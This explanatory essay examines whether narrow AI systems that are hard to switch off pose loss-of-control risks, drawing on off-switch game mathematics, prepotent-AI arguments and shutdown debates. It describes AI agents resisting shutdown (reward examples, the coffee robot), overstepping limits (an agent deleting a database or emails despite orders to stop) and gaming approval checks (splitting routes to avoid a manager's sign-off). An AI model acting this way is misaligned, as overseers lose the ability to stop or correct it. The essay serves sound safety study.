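# Whether AI systems that are hard to switch off pose a loss-of-control risk even at narrow levels of capability

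## What it means for an AI system to be hard to switch off

An AI system is hard to switch off when the people who want to stop it cannot do so in time, completely, or without unacceptable losses. Most AI systems are not hard to switch off, because they run on computers whose owners can close an account, cut a connection or pull a plug. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, grant that this is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings. Concern about losing control of machines nevertheless dates from the early days of computing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Legislators have now taken it up. The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, cites a European Union rule that high-risk AI systems must have a stop button or something similar, and a bill before the US Congress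 called the AI Kill Switch Act.

People often assume that only a machine with general intelligence, meaning ability at or above human level across most intellectual tasks, could get past an off switch. The rival claim is that a system can become hard or impossible to stop while its abilities are still narrow. Much of the disagreement is about definitions, because "hard to stop", "narrow" and "loss of control" each have several meanings.

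### Four ways a stop can fail

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that "just switch it off" assumes people will notice the danger in time, can reach the components where the activity is running, and can interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. Any of these assumptions can fail even if the system does nothing to resist. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for the field, adds the possibility that a system acts to prevent people from shutting it down. A system can therefore be hard to stop for four reasons: resistance, speed, spread, and dependence or lack of authority.

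A system resists being switched off when it acts to prevent the shutdown. For example, a software agent might delete the script that would shut it down. According to Perez, a train resists stopping only through its momentum and a chemical reaction only through thermodynamics, but a capable agent can model the mechanism that would halt it and work around it.

A system that acts quickly can be hard to stop in time, even when its off switch works. A paper shredder, for example, can destroy a contract before anyone reaches the plug. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent sells off an investor's holdings faster than the investor can read the confirmations, and unwinding the trades afterwards is slow, costly and incomplete.

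Stopping one copy of an AI system leaves any other copies running. How serious this is depends on where the copies are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward, technically, if the systems are contained in data centres, and treats tracking down the hardware as a separate task if they are not. People can also make the copies themselves. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall such a model once it is released. Each person who runs a copy can still turn that copy off, but neither the developer nor a government can turn off all of them.

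Finally, a system can be hard to switch off because people depend on it, because stopping it is dangerous, or because the people present lack the authority to stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe organisations that have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but find it hard to do so because they have no workable alternative. A hospital in a power cut is in the same position if its only generator is running badly. Stopping is dangerous in a chemical plant, for example, where an abrupt halt can release heat and pressure that the running process keeps under control. To illustrate a lack of authority, Perez imagines an AI agent letting a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. In larger systems, he finds that the developer, the company that deploys the system and the operator of the computers can each halt only a part.

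Only resistance requires anything like a goal, and only in the weak sense that the system's behaviour tends towards some outcome and adjusts when something gets in the way. The system does not have to want to survive. The shredder and the generator have no goals even in this sense, and a trading program that has no representation of its off switch can still act too fast for its owners to stop it. Behaviour that looks like resistance may also be a mistake, as when a program carries on after an order to stop because it misread the order. An observer often cannot tell which has happened. The term "shutdown resistance" therefore covers any behaviour that prevents, delays or ignores an attempt to stop a system, whatever the cause.

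### Agents, reward and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, shows most easily how a machine could come to act against its off switch. The learner, called the agent, observes its situation, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and then repeats these steps. A full sequence of these steps, from start to finish, is an episode, and the rule the agent uses to choose its actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of rewards over the episode, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that usually makes later rewards count for less.

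Suppose an agent earns one point per step for ten steps, future points are not discounted (γ = 1), and a supervisor always halts the agent after the fourth step. The agent collects four points. If it can spend its first step blocking the switch, earning nothing on that step, it collects nine. The agent therefore has an instrumental incentive to stay on, because staying on earns it more points, even though no one told it to value staying on. Whether it learns to block the switch depends on the learning method and on what it encounters during training. The shutdown problem is how to design a useful agent that stops when told to and tries neither to prevent that order nor to cause it.

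Reward does not fully determine what an agent learns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Developers first train language models to predict text and then adjust them further, often with reinforcement learning. A language model connected to tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line becomes a language model agent, which can carry out tasks over many steps. Perez writes that, unlike a chatbot, an agent takes the action instead of describing it.

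### Three meanings of "narrow"

A narrow system, in the usual sense, is competent in one domain or a few, such as playing chess, setting prices or balancing a power grid. It may be far better than any person at its task. Even if it can do nothing else, it can be hard to stop simply because it works very fast or because many people rely on it.

Some writers instead have in mind a weak system, one that is worse than a competent adult at nearly everything. Examples include the simple agents that researchers train to move around a grid. Such an agent might learn to avoid an off switch placed in the grid, but it could not stop an engineer from cutting its power.

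For resistance to shutdown, the most important sense of "narrow" is lopsided, meaning strong in the few skills that help a system stay on and possibly poor at the rest. A computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine and does little else, is a crude example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists abilities that researchers have proposed as relevant to losing control, including evading oversight, self-copying, deceiving and persuading people, inferring what people believe, recognizing when one is being tested, and carrying out long plans despite obstacles. Copying files to another server may need little general competence, but deceiving a suspicious engineer for a month probably needs a lot, and it is far from clear that a system could have all of these abilities without being broadly capable.

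Today's language models have broad but uneven capabilities, which researchers call "jagged", so they fit none of these descriptions neatly. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that perform at expert level on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, for example, the best model on one benchmark read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

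Which abilities a system is strong in matters here as much as how uneven they are. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for a set of AI systems, and two Gemini 3 models were the strongest overall. The high points included general knowledge, language and social understanding. The low points included planning actions, reasoning about means and ends, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. This is mildly reassuring, since a system would need to plan in order to stay on against opposition. But ranking a model's abilities against one another does not show how good the worst of them is, and newer models have appeared since. A system that is weak at reading clocks may also still be strong at computer security. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) singles out systems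 with the most advanced hacking skills, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for continuous monitoring, in case they could power agents that carry out cyber operations entirely on their own.

### Degrees of loss of control

People have lost control of a system when they want to end its effects but can no longer stop, correct or contain it. Sources disagree about how bad the situation must be to count as loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this could include a chatbot that cheats on a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

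Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works to find out what outcomes people have in mind when they write about loss of control. They found 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost of the damage. They plotted those 12 by severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They used the results to distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

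The mildest is Deviation, in which a system departs from what people intended but does limited damage and is easy to contain. For example, a coding system wiped a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when asked only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues do not count such events as loss of control. Their threshold is about $1.4 billion of damage, based on one the US government used in 2011 for national-level cyber incidents and adjusted for inflation.

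The first category above the line is Bounded loss of control, where the damage is great and containment is difficult but possible. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this category. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports almost stop working, and people eventually take the affected systems offline while the AI resists removal. The other four scenarios end in human extinction and make up Strict loss of control, from which recovery is impossible. Andrew Critch and David Krueger's "prepotent AI", a system that would transform the Earth as much as humanity has and that humanity could not stop, is towards the strict end of this range.

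A small loss of control differs from a permanent one in whether people can regain control afterwards. In the database case, the users failed to direct the system at a crucial moment, but regaining control of it was simple, whether or not they could recover the data. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which does not stand the fallen ones back up, so damage can last even when control returns quickly. In a permanent loss, nothing anyone does can stop the harm. Such a loss need not kill everyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which bases its framework on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery, allows for futures in which people survive but stay marginal indefinitely.

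The Apollo scheme uses the same dollar estimate for severity and for persistence, so every scenario that is high on one axis is equally high on the other. The chart therefore has no natural place for a nearly harmless program that nobody can remove, or for a disaster that ends by itself within minutes. This weakness matters particularly for narrow systems, because fast or widely copied ones might well produce such cases.

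Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define loss of control much more broadly in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They describe control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stress that it is always relative to who has it and at what level. A company, for example, can lose control of something while its government keeps it. Under this definition, people can lose control to AI far below superintelligence, even if no machine gains control, as when courts receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can sift through. The claim that narrow systems can cause loss of control is then almost trivially true, but the definition also covers many problems that switching off an AI system would not solve.

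Researchers also disagree about whether loss of control includes passive loss, in which people hand decisions to AI systems until they can no longer oversee them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) exclude it in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They study only systems that seek power, though they accept that people could also lose control of a system that is merely unpredictable.

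### From attempt to harm

The case that a resisting system is dangerous has three links: the system tries to avoid being stopped, it succeeds, and the result is grave. Written as a probability, the risk is

P(tries) × P(succeeds, given that it tries) × P(grave result, given that it succeeds).

If a system tried to resist shutdown in half of all cases, succeeded in one attempt in a hundred, and did grave harm in one success in a hundred, the chance of grave harm per attempted shutdown would be one in 20,000. These figures are invented, but they show that the chance of grave harm can be low even when a system often tries to resist. The total risk also depends on how many shutdowns operators attempt. At this rate, a million attempts would lead to about 50 cases of grave harm on average.

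Whether a language model's attempt to avoid being switched off succeeds depends on the software around it. A command to copy itself is only text until the surrounding program executes it, as Perez points out, and an operator can revoke that program's passwords whatever the model writes. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) includes this distinction between attempt and success in its definition of loss of control. The system must take an action outside what its operator authorised, the action must change something in the observable world, and no safeguard may interrupt the change. The definition is strict about whether an action succeeds but very lenient about how serious it must be, since the unauthorised deletion of a single file would qualify.

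Laboratory results alone do not establish the later links in the chain. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties such as self-preservation and strategic deception, using evidence on systems available up to mid-2025. None scored high on external validity, the degree to which a finding holds outside the experiment. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence, not the odds. Leading arguments that AI threatens human existence assume that people could not easily shut down a malfunctioning agent. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that the existing case for concern needs substantial further assumptions and evidence.

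The three links depend on ability to different degrees. Trying to resist being switched off may take very little, as the ten-step agent suggests. Success depends on how the system's skills compare with those of the people and safeguards against it. Gravity depends heavily on where people have put the system, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the relevant factors as how critical the surroundings are, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. A mediocre program with authority over a power grid may therefore cause more serious harm than a brilliant one confined to a chat window. When a system is hard to stop because of its speed, its spread or people's dependence on it, the first link no longer applies, and what matters is whether anyone could have stopped it in time and how much harm it did first.

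## The argument that control can be lost before general intelligence

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, made an early version of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He observed that "over a limited range of operation" machines act far faster and more precisely than people. A machine can therefore outdo people at a task without being more intelligent, and people may work out what it did only long after it has finished. Wiener compared this delay to that of a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react.

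Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, although it was still clumsy in the endgame. Wiener concluded that such machines escape their makers' "completely effective control", meaning that the programmer could no longer foresee or direct the machine's play. The programmer could still turn it off, so this was not yet a loss of control in the sense that matters here.

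What connects the two is information. People control a machine by watching it and then acting on what they see. Wiener compared an operator who cannot keep up to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the body does not register its own position. An operator with a working off switch may likewise not know "until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener gave no formula, but his point amounts to a condition. A stop comes in time only if

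time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible.

This condition does not depend on how intelligent the machine is, so the argument applies to narrow systems, and ordinary automation has produced real cases. The condition also suggests remedies, which are to slow the machine down, limit how much it may do before someone approves more, or keep it away from anything irreversible. A system can meet the condition without causing much harm.

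Another of Wiener's examples has little to do with speed. A bottle factory runs on a program that maximises output, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He had plenty of time to switch the program off, but he did not notice that it had the wrong purpose. Wiener also expected the danger of machines dominating people to grow as the machines became more capable. He compared them to slaves, whose owners wanted them to be both clever and obedient.

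### Prepotent AI

Sixty years later, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, made a much larger claim: AI could conceivably cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. They call an AI technology prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

- **At least as impactful as humanity.** The effects would be at least as significant as everything people have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
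- **Unstoppable to humanity.** No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should. Merely changing the nature of the transformation does not count as stopping it.

The definition of prepotent AI sets no minimum level of intelligence. It covers groups of separate programs as well as single agents, because Critch and Krueger count any collection of automated decision-making units as an AI system. But it excludes a system that people could stop if they agreed to, even if it keeps running because they cannot agree.

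Critch and Krueger avoid starting from superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. They think many of those skills are unnecessary for a catastrophe, so they name three smaller sets of abilities that would be enough. Technological autonomy is the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals in new research and engineering. Replication speed is the ability to self-replicate and consume the Earth's physical resources too quickly for people to intervene. Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources.

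### Whether those abilities are narrow

Technological autonomy is too broad to count as a narrow capability in any useful sense. Science and engineering include chemistry, software, medicine, manufacturing and much else, and outperforming all the best people in these fields at once would take long-range planning and a good understanding of how things go wrong outside the laboratory. Such a system might have uneven abilities and judge character poorly, for example, but it could presumably build whatever it lacked. A system that excelled only at designing proteins would be narrow, but it would depend on people to choose the projects and run the experiments.

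Social acumen is not obviously narrow either. Critch and Krueger illustrate it with the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to one person's influential use of language in a time of unrest. However, Hitler had general human intelligence and a state behind him, and other people eventually stopped him, though it took a world war. The example shows that persuasion can do enormous harm, but not that a narrow system could do the persuading or that nobody could stop it.

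The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a better example of influence without much intelligence. In a 2019 online exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described Facebook's platform as super-powerful though "not super-smart", because it connects with billions of people for hours every day. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, had pointed out that the company no longer set the platform to maximise clicks or time spent. Russell thought this proved his point, since the company had originally chosen the wrong objective. He added that the public could not switch the platform off, because it belonged to a corporation built to maximise profit. Even so, the platform is not prepotent, because its owner could close it.

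Replication speed is the most plausible example of a narrow ability that could be enough to cause a loss of control, and Critch and Krueger support it with an analogy to viruses. A virus can destroy a large organism as a side effect of taking its cells apart to copy itself. It can do this without being more intelligent than the organism, because it only has to solve the specific problem of overwhelming or getting around the immune system.

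This does show that something with no general ability can destroy something that has it. LeCun, who thinks fears of an AI takeover are misplaced, uses the same example to argue that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to simple attacks, since a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. He also argues that people could build machines solely to neutralise a rogue AI, because "specialized machines always beat general ones". But if that is true, it helps attackers as much as defenders, and a machine that specialised in defeating people would not need general intelligence.

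The analogy is less helpful for judging whether humanity as a whole could stop such a system, because the host in the analogy is a single body, while humanity can also respond with quarantines, vaccines and entirely new ideas. The smallpox virus, which has no intelligence, killed people for centuries, but humans eventually used their general intelligence to eradicate it through a vaccination campaign.

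Whether people can contain a self-copying program depends partly on whether they can remove copies faster than it makes them. With enough vulnerable machines, a program that doubles every hour could go from one copy to more than a million in 20 hours, long before defenders who needed a week to write a fix had finished it. Some computer worms have spread too fast for people to react. But defenders remove copies faster as they learn, and a program that has only one way into a machine cannot invent another. It has to do its damage before defenders catch up, as in Wiener's condition, or adapt, which takes broader ability or selection among its copies.

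A worm is also far from prepotence because it runs on chips that people make, power and cool. To consume the Earth's resources without human help, it would have to control mines, factories and power stations, which would take many of the skills that make technological autonomy so broad. A virus's ability to get past an immune system comes from natural selection over many generations, rather than from its own reasoning. A program could get a comparable ability from a human programmer, and it could then be narrow itself while depending on that person's general intelligence.

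Narrow systems might also become dangerous in combination. In one of Critch and Krueger's scenarios, a group deploys a powerful system that lacks one key ability. A second group publishes an algorithm that supplies the ability, and the system learns about it and becomes prepotent, although neither group built a prepotent system alone. In another scenario, fully automated companies take over finance, manufacturing and mining until the machine economy can expand without people. No single program in that economy has to be generally intelligent, but together the programs would be competent at most of what an economy does, so this scenario is a way for general ability to emerge without anyone planning it.

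### The game of dominance

The German writer Karl von Wendt treats control as a game between an AI system and people who want a different outcome from the one it is working toward. The people try to correct the system, for example by turning it off. If it can get around nearly all their measures and still reach its goal, it has won what von Wendt calls the "game of dominance" and is uncontrollable. Machines have become superhuman at chess and Go without being superhuman at everything, and he thinks a system could win the game of dominance in the same way, with only the skills needed to beat its opponents in the situation at hand.

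To win, the AI has to model the world, plan, act through machines or people, check the results and adjust its plan. It also has to recognise itself as part of the plan. Von Wendt, following the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, calls this strategic awareness. It does not require consciousness. A delivery robot would have it if its planning accounted for the fact that it can't deliver the parcel while switched off. Von Wendt thinks that other human abilities, such as moving around in space, using tools and understanding physical processes, may matter less.

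Chess and Go are misleading comparisons in some ways. Their rules are fixed, both players can see the whole board, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. People trying to stop a machine can do things not covered by any fixed set of rules, such as seizing the hardware or passing a law, and a machine cannot practise against real governments. Wiener saw a similar problem with machines for fighting a nuclear war. He wrote that gaining enough experience from real wars "would probably see humanity already wiped out", so the machines would have to learn from war games. A machine might then win on points with a strategy that destroyed the country it was defending.

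How much ability a system needs to avoid being switched off depends on who is trying to switch it off. Speed or a single trick might be enough against one distracted user, but a company's security team would be harder to beat. Against several governments acting together, the system would have to cope with countermeasures nobody had tried before, perhaps for months, and persuade people to do any physical work it could not do itself. This would require it to model the world, plan, persuade and adapt, which together are a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

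Von Wendt's argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about timing. A system could become uncontrollable somewhat before it matched people at everything, so the danger could begin before the date forecast for general intelligence. That seems right, but it is much weaker than the claim that a narrow system could defeat humanity.

### Whether machines need a survival drive

Von Wendt's argument, unlike Wiener's, requires the machine to have a motive, and some researchers doubt that machines would have one. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and LeCun argue that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, while AI systems did not evolve and so did not need one. They suggest that people link intelligence with dominance because the two went together in human evolutionary history. The two do not always go together in other species.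 Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but female orangutans do not seek dominance.

Russell replied that a goal can give a machine a motive to resist being switched off. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person who might switch it off, and a button that switches off the person. The best way to get the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody has given the robot emotions or a wish to live. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the person will switch the robot off before it succeeds with probability p, and pressing the button reduces the robot's reward by c. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − c and leaving it alone is worth 1 − p, so the robot does better by pressing it if p is greater than c. In Russell's example c is zero, so any chance of being switched off is enough. Later proofs extend the result to many other goals.

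Zador objected that attacking people would usually be risky for a robot, because they might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. This is a good reason to expect less resistance, particularly from weak systems, but a robot would still have a motive to resist being switched off whenever the risk was low.

LeCun's objections were mostly about design. He argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on. He said engineers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that they could correct the objective if something unforeseen happened. Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who also took part, thought the disagreement was about whether people could solve this problem and how small a chance of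 failure they should accept.

LeCun's position has changed little since. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects built-in guardrails to make future AI systems safe by construction, and he compares the task to making aeroplanes safe. In the debate he acknowledged that early jetliners lost wings. Engineers could learn from those crashes because they could ground the remaining planes and fix the design. The comparison is therefore reassuring for ordinary narrow systems, but less so for a system that nobody could stop after its first serious failure.

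In a 2026 essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that a chess engine about to deliver checkmate will not resist being switched off, even though it cannot win while it is off. He thinks developers should give AI systems goals that apply only while the system is running and are always subject to further instructions. They might also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero.

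The chess engine, however, can only choose legal moves, and its model of the world doesn't include its power supply. It lacks strategic awareness, and many narrow systems will be harmless in this respect for the same reason. But a narrow system that can affect its off switch might still interfere with it. The agent that earns a point per step, for example, might learn from reward alone to block its switch.

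Boudry's zero-reward rule also depends on people noticing the resistance. Suppose people detect resistance with probability q, and it always works when they don't. With the numbers from the coffee example, and ignoring the effort of resisting, the agent's expected reward is 1 − q if it resists and 1 − p if it does not. The agent still does better by resisting if people are less likely to detect resistance than to switch off an agent that leaves the switch alone.

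Boudry criticizes the survival-drive argument but makes an exception for AI systems that copy themselves outside human control. Natural selection would act on the copies, and after millions of rounds he would expect the survivors to resist every attempt to switch them off, even if they were not clever. He therefore takes Critch and Krueger's replication scenario seriously and thinks people should probably ban self-replicating AI.

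### Whether unstoppable means catastrophic

Something can be very hard to stop without being a catastrophe. Critch and Krueger mention the internet, which has no owner and is not easy to shut down by legitimate means. They also use a separate term, "unsurvivable AI", for prepotent AI that makes the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

According to the Human Fragility Argument, most possible states of the Earth would be fatal to humans, because people need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a limited range of temperatures and pressures. Machines, by contrast, can operate under the ocean and on Mars. So if an AI system keeps transforming the planet and nobody can stop it, the likely result is a state fatal to humans, unless people have made great efforts to keep the system safe.

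This argument is persuasive about a system picked at random, and Critch and Krueger do compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet. But developers do not pick systems at random, and any real system would start from an Earth where people can live. A system that relied on people to run its power stations would also stop working soon after those people died. That dependence would not prevent terrible harm short of extinction, and it would end once the system could run the power stations itself. Critch and Krueger leave open how much care developers would need to take.

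The argument also applies only to systems that are already transforming the Earth, not to a nuisance program that nobody can fully erase. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) goes further, arguing that the harm from any narrow system is limited to particular domains, however dire it is there. Its examples include an agent that was supposed to win a virtual race but went round in circles collecting points. The claim is true of that agent but less convincing for a system that runs a power grid, because many other domains depend on electricity. The essay also counts GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 as narrow, although both can write, program and hold a conversation on most subjects.

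*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, holds that disastrous outcomes do not require artificial general intelligence. Definitions of loss of control differ on this point. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that some explicitly refer to superintelligence, while one of Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". It adds that loss of control need not begin with a system pursuing the wrong goals, since an ordinary malfunction could cause it if the system already had enough capability, resources and permissions. People could give a narrow system access that it would otherwise need broad abilities to obtain, which makes severe but limited harm from such a system easier to imagine than extinction.

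### From the systems of 2020 to those of 2026

Critch and Krueger did not think any existing system was close to prepotence. They judged the AI systems of 2020 too limited in both capabilities and uses to pose existential risks. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still described loss of control as hypothetical. It defined the term as applying to general-purpose AI and concluded that, for control to be lost, a system would need certain abilities well beyond those of systems at the time.

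*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise judged the abilities of AI systems in 2025 insufficient, and its definition of loss of control gave artificial general intelligence as an example of the systems involved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* leaves that example out. This may be only a change of wording, but the newer document also reports credible fears that some AI systems could soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". It links those fears to highly autonomous, general-purpose systems, so they are not evidence that narrow systems are enough. It also treats the test results so far as evidence of separate abilities, which is weaker than evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. Uuk and colleagues similarly note that the dynamics described in theory may emerge only at capability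 levels that current systems have not reached.

Krueger has become much more alarmed since 2020. His *Rogue AI is already here* (2026) describes how an AI agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, and ignored her repeated instructions to stop. He sees this and two other incidents from the same few weeks as a pattern, and he calls for a global shutdown of advanced AI development. The incident shows that an agent far short of prepotence can ignore an order to stop. But it is weak evidence about narrow systems, because agents of this kind usually run on language models with broad abilities. Yue was also able to shut hers down.

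## Off-switch games: when a machine gains by leaving its switch alone

Russell's coffee robot has a fixed goal, so it treats a hand reaching for the off switch only as an obstacle. Three years before that debate, Russell and three colleagues had studied a machine that instead treats the hand as evidence that fetching the coffee may be a mistake. Their paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), models mathematically when such a machine does better by leaving its switch alone.

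### The moves and the payoffs

The game has two players, a human and a machine, and one action that the machine might take. The action is worth U to the human, where U can be positive or negative. The human knows U but cannot simply write it down for the machine, which has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The machine's aim is to get the human as much value as possible, so both players receive the same payoff. The machine moves first and has three options:

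1. It acts at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the switch. The payoff is U.
2. It switches itself off. The payoff is 0.
3. It proposes the action and waits. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

The machine's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

Here E means the average over the values the machine thinks U might have, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action when it is worth U, so E[π(U)U] is the average payoff from waiting. The second term, max(E[U], 0), is the average payoff from the better of the other two options, acting at once or switching itself off. If Δ is positive, the machine does best by waiting. If Δ is negative, it does better by acting at once when E[U] is positive and by switching itself off when E[U] is negative.

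Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first consider a rational human, who allows the action whenever U is at least zero and otherwise stops it. They prove that Δ is never negative, and that it is positive if the machine gives some probability to U being above zero and some to U being below zero. By waiting, the machine keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with zero. It gains by waiting even if it is 99.9% sure that the action is good, though the gain is then small.

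The result changes for a machine that is certain of U. If the human is rational, waiting is still optimal, but Δ is zero, so the machine gains nothing by leaving the switch alone. If there is any chance that the human will decide wrongly, the machine does better by not waiting.

The human's choice also has to depend on U. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better for the machine than its best alternative. The paper compares this to an earlier result by Nate Soares and colleagues, in which a machine is at best indifferent to its switch.

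### A worked example

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p, which is above one half, and −10 otherwise. The human decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. If the machine acts at once, its average payoff is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1).

If it waits, the action goes ahead when it is good and the human is right, or when it is bad and the human is wrong. The average payoff is

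10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

Subtracting the first from the second gives

Δ = 10(1 − p − e).

The machine's own chance of being wrong is 1 − p, so it waits only if the human errs less often than that.

| Machine's confidence, p | Incentive to wait, Δ | Human error rate below which it waits | Δ if the human errs 5% of the time | Δ if the human errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 − 10e | 40% | 3.5 | 2 |
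| 0.9 | 1 − 10e | 10% | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | −10e | none | −0.5 | −2 |

The first two machines would defer to an operator who is wrong one time in 20, but the third would not. That choice depends on the machine's confidence, not its accuracy, so a machine that is certain but mistaken bypasses the operator just as readily as one that is certain and right.

The comparison of error rates works so neatly only because the possible gain and the possible loss are equal. If a good action gains G and a bad one loses L, and acting is still better on average than switching off, then

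Δ = (1 − p)(1 − e)L − peG.

The first term is the harm the human prevents, and the second is the benefit the human blocks by mistake. Suppose a machine is 99% sure that its action is good, gains 10 if it is right and loses 500 if it is wrong, and has an operator who is wrong one time in five. Acting at once is worth 4.9 on average and waiting is worth about 6.9, so the machine waits even though the operator errs 20 times as often as it does. A machine that accounts for the possibility of disaster therefore has a reason to wait even when it is very confident.

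Sometimes bypassing the human is the right thing to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. To model adults, they assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, so that the chance of approval rises smoothly with U: π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone human. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

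Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C).

The first term multiplies the machine's uncertainty by π′(U), the rate at which approval becomes more likely as the action gets better. In the second term, P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The whole second term is the loss those overrulings would cause if they were independent of U.

A machine that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, so designers have a reason not to make machines as uncertain as possible. In the group's simulations, the loss in usefulness grew when the machine had more actions to choose from.

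### What follows for narrow systems

A system with a fixed objective is in the bottom row of the table. It has no uncertainty about its goal, so it gains by bypassing any operator who might stop it at the wrong moment. The calculation doesn't require general intelligence. For example, a program might plan delivery routes, with a manager who must approve any route costing more than $500. If the manager sometimes rejects routes that the program scores highly, the program can raise its score by splitting an $800 route into two $400 ones. It doesn't need to have a model of the manager, since a search through possible plans could find the split just because split routes go ahead more often.

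The meaning of e also changes when the objective is fixed. In the original game, the machine and the human share a goal, so e measures real mistakes. But if the program's objective leaves out something people care about, such as the drivers' need for sleep, a manager who rightly rejects an exhausting route still lowers the score, so the rejection counts as an error. Better human judgement therefore does not remove the incentive, and might even strengthen it, because a more careful manager would reject more of these routes.

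The incentive matters only if the system can bypass the operator, which a chess engine cannot do. The original game also assumes that bypassing does not reduce the machine's payoff. If it reduces the payoff by c, a machine with no uncertainty in the worked example bypasses the operator only when 10e is greater than c. Engineers can therefore make a narrow system safer without changing its goal, by removing the bypass or raising c. Experiments are needed to show whether a trained agent finds an available bypass, and some small agents have learned to disable a switch.

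A machine can be sure of its goal but unsure of its facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a human may know something crucial that the machine does not, which would make the off switch useful even if the machine knew exactly what the human wanted. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) therefore counts a goal as "settled" only if the machine treats being overruled as no evidence of a mistake, either in the goal or in how it pursues it. Clark accepts that people disagree about how common machines with settled goals are. A narrow system that treated a stop as a sign of a faulty sensor would have some reason to leave its switch alone. But a program that just maximises a score does not treat a stop as evidence of a mistake unless someone designs it to.

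### Learning what the human wants

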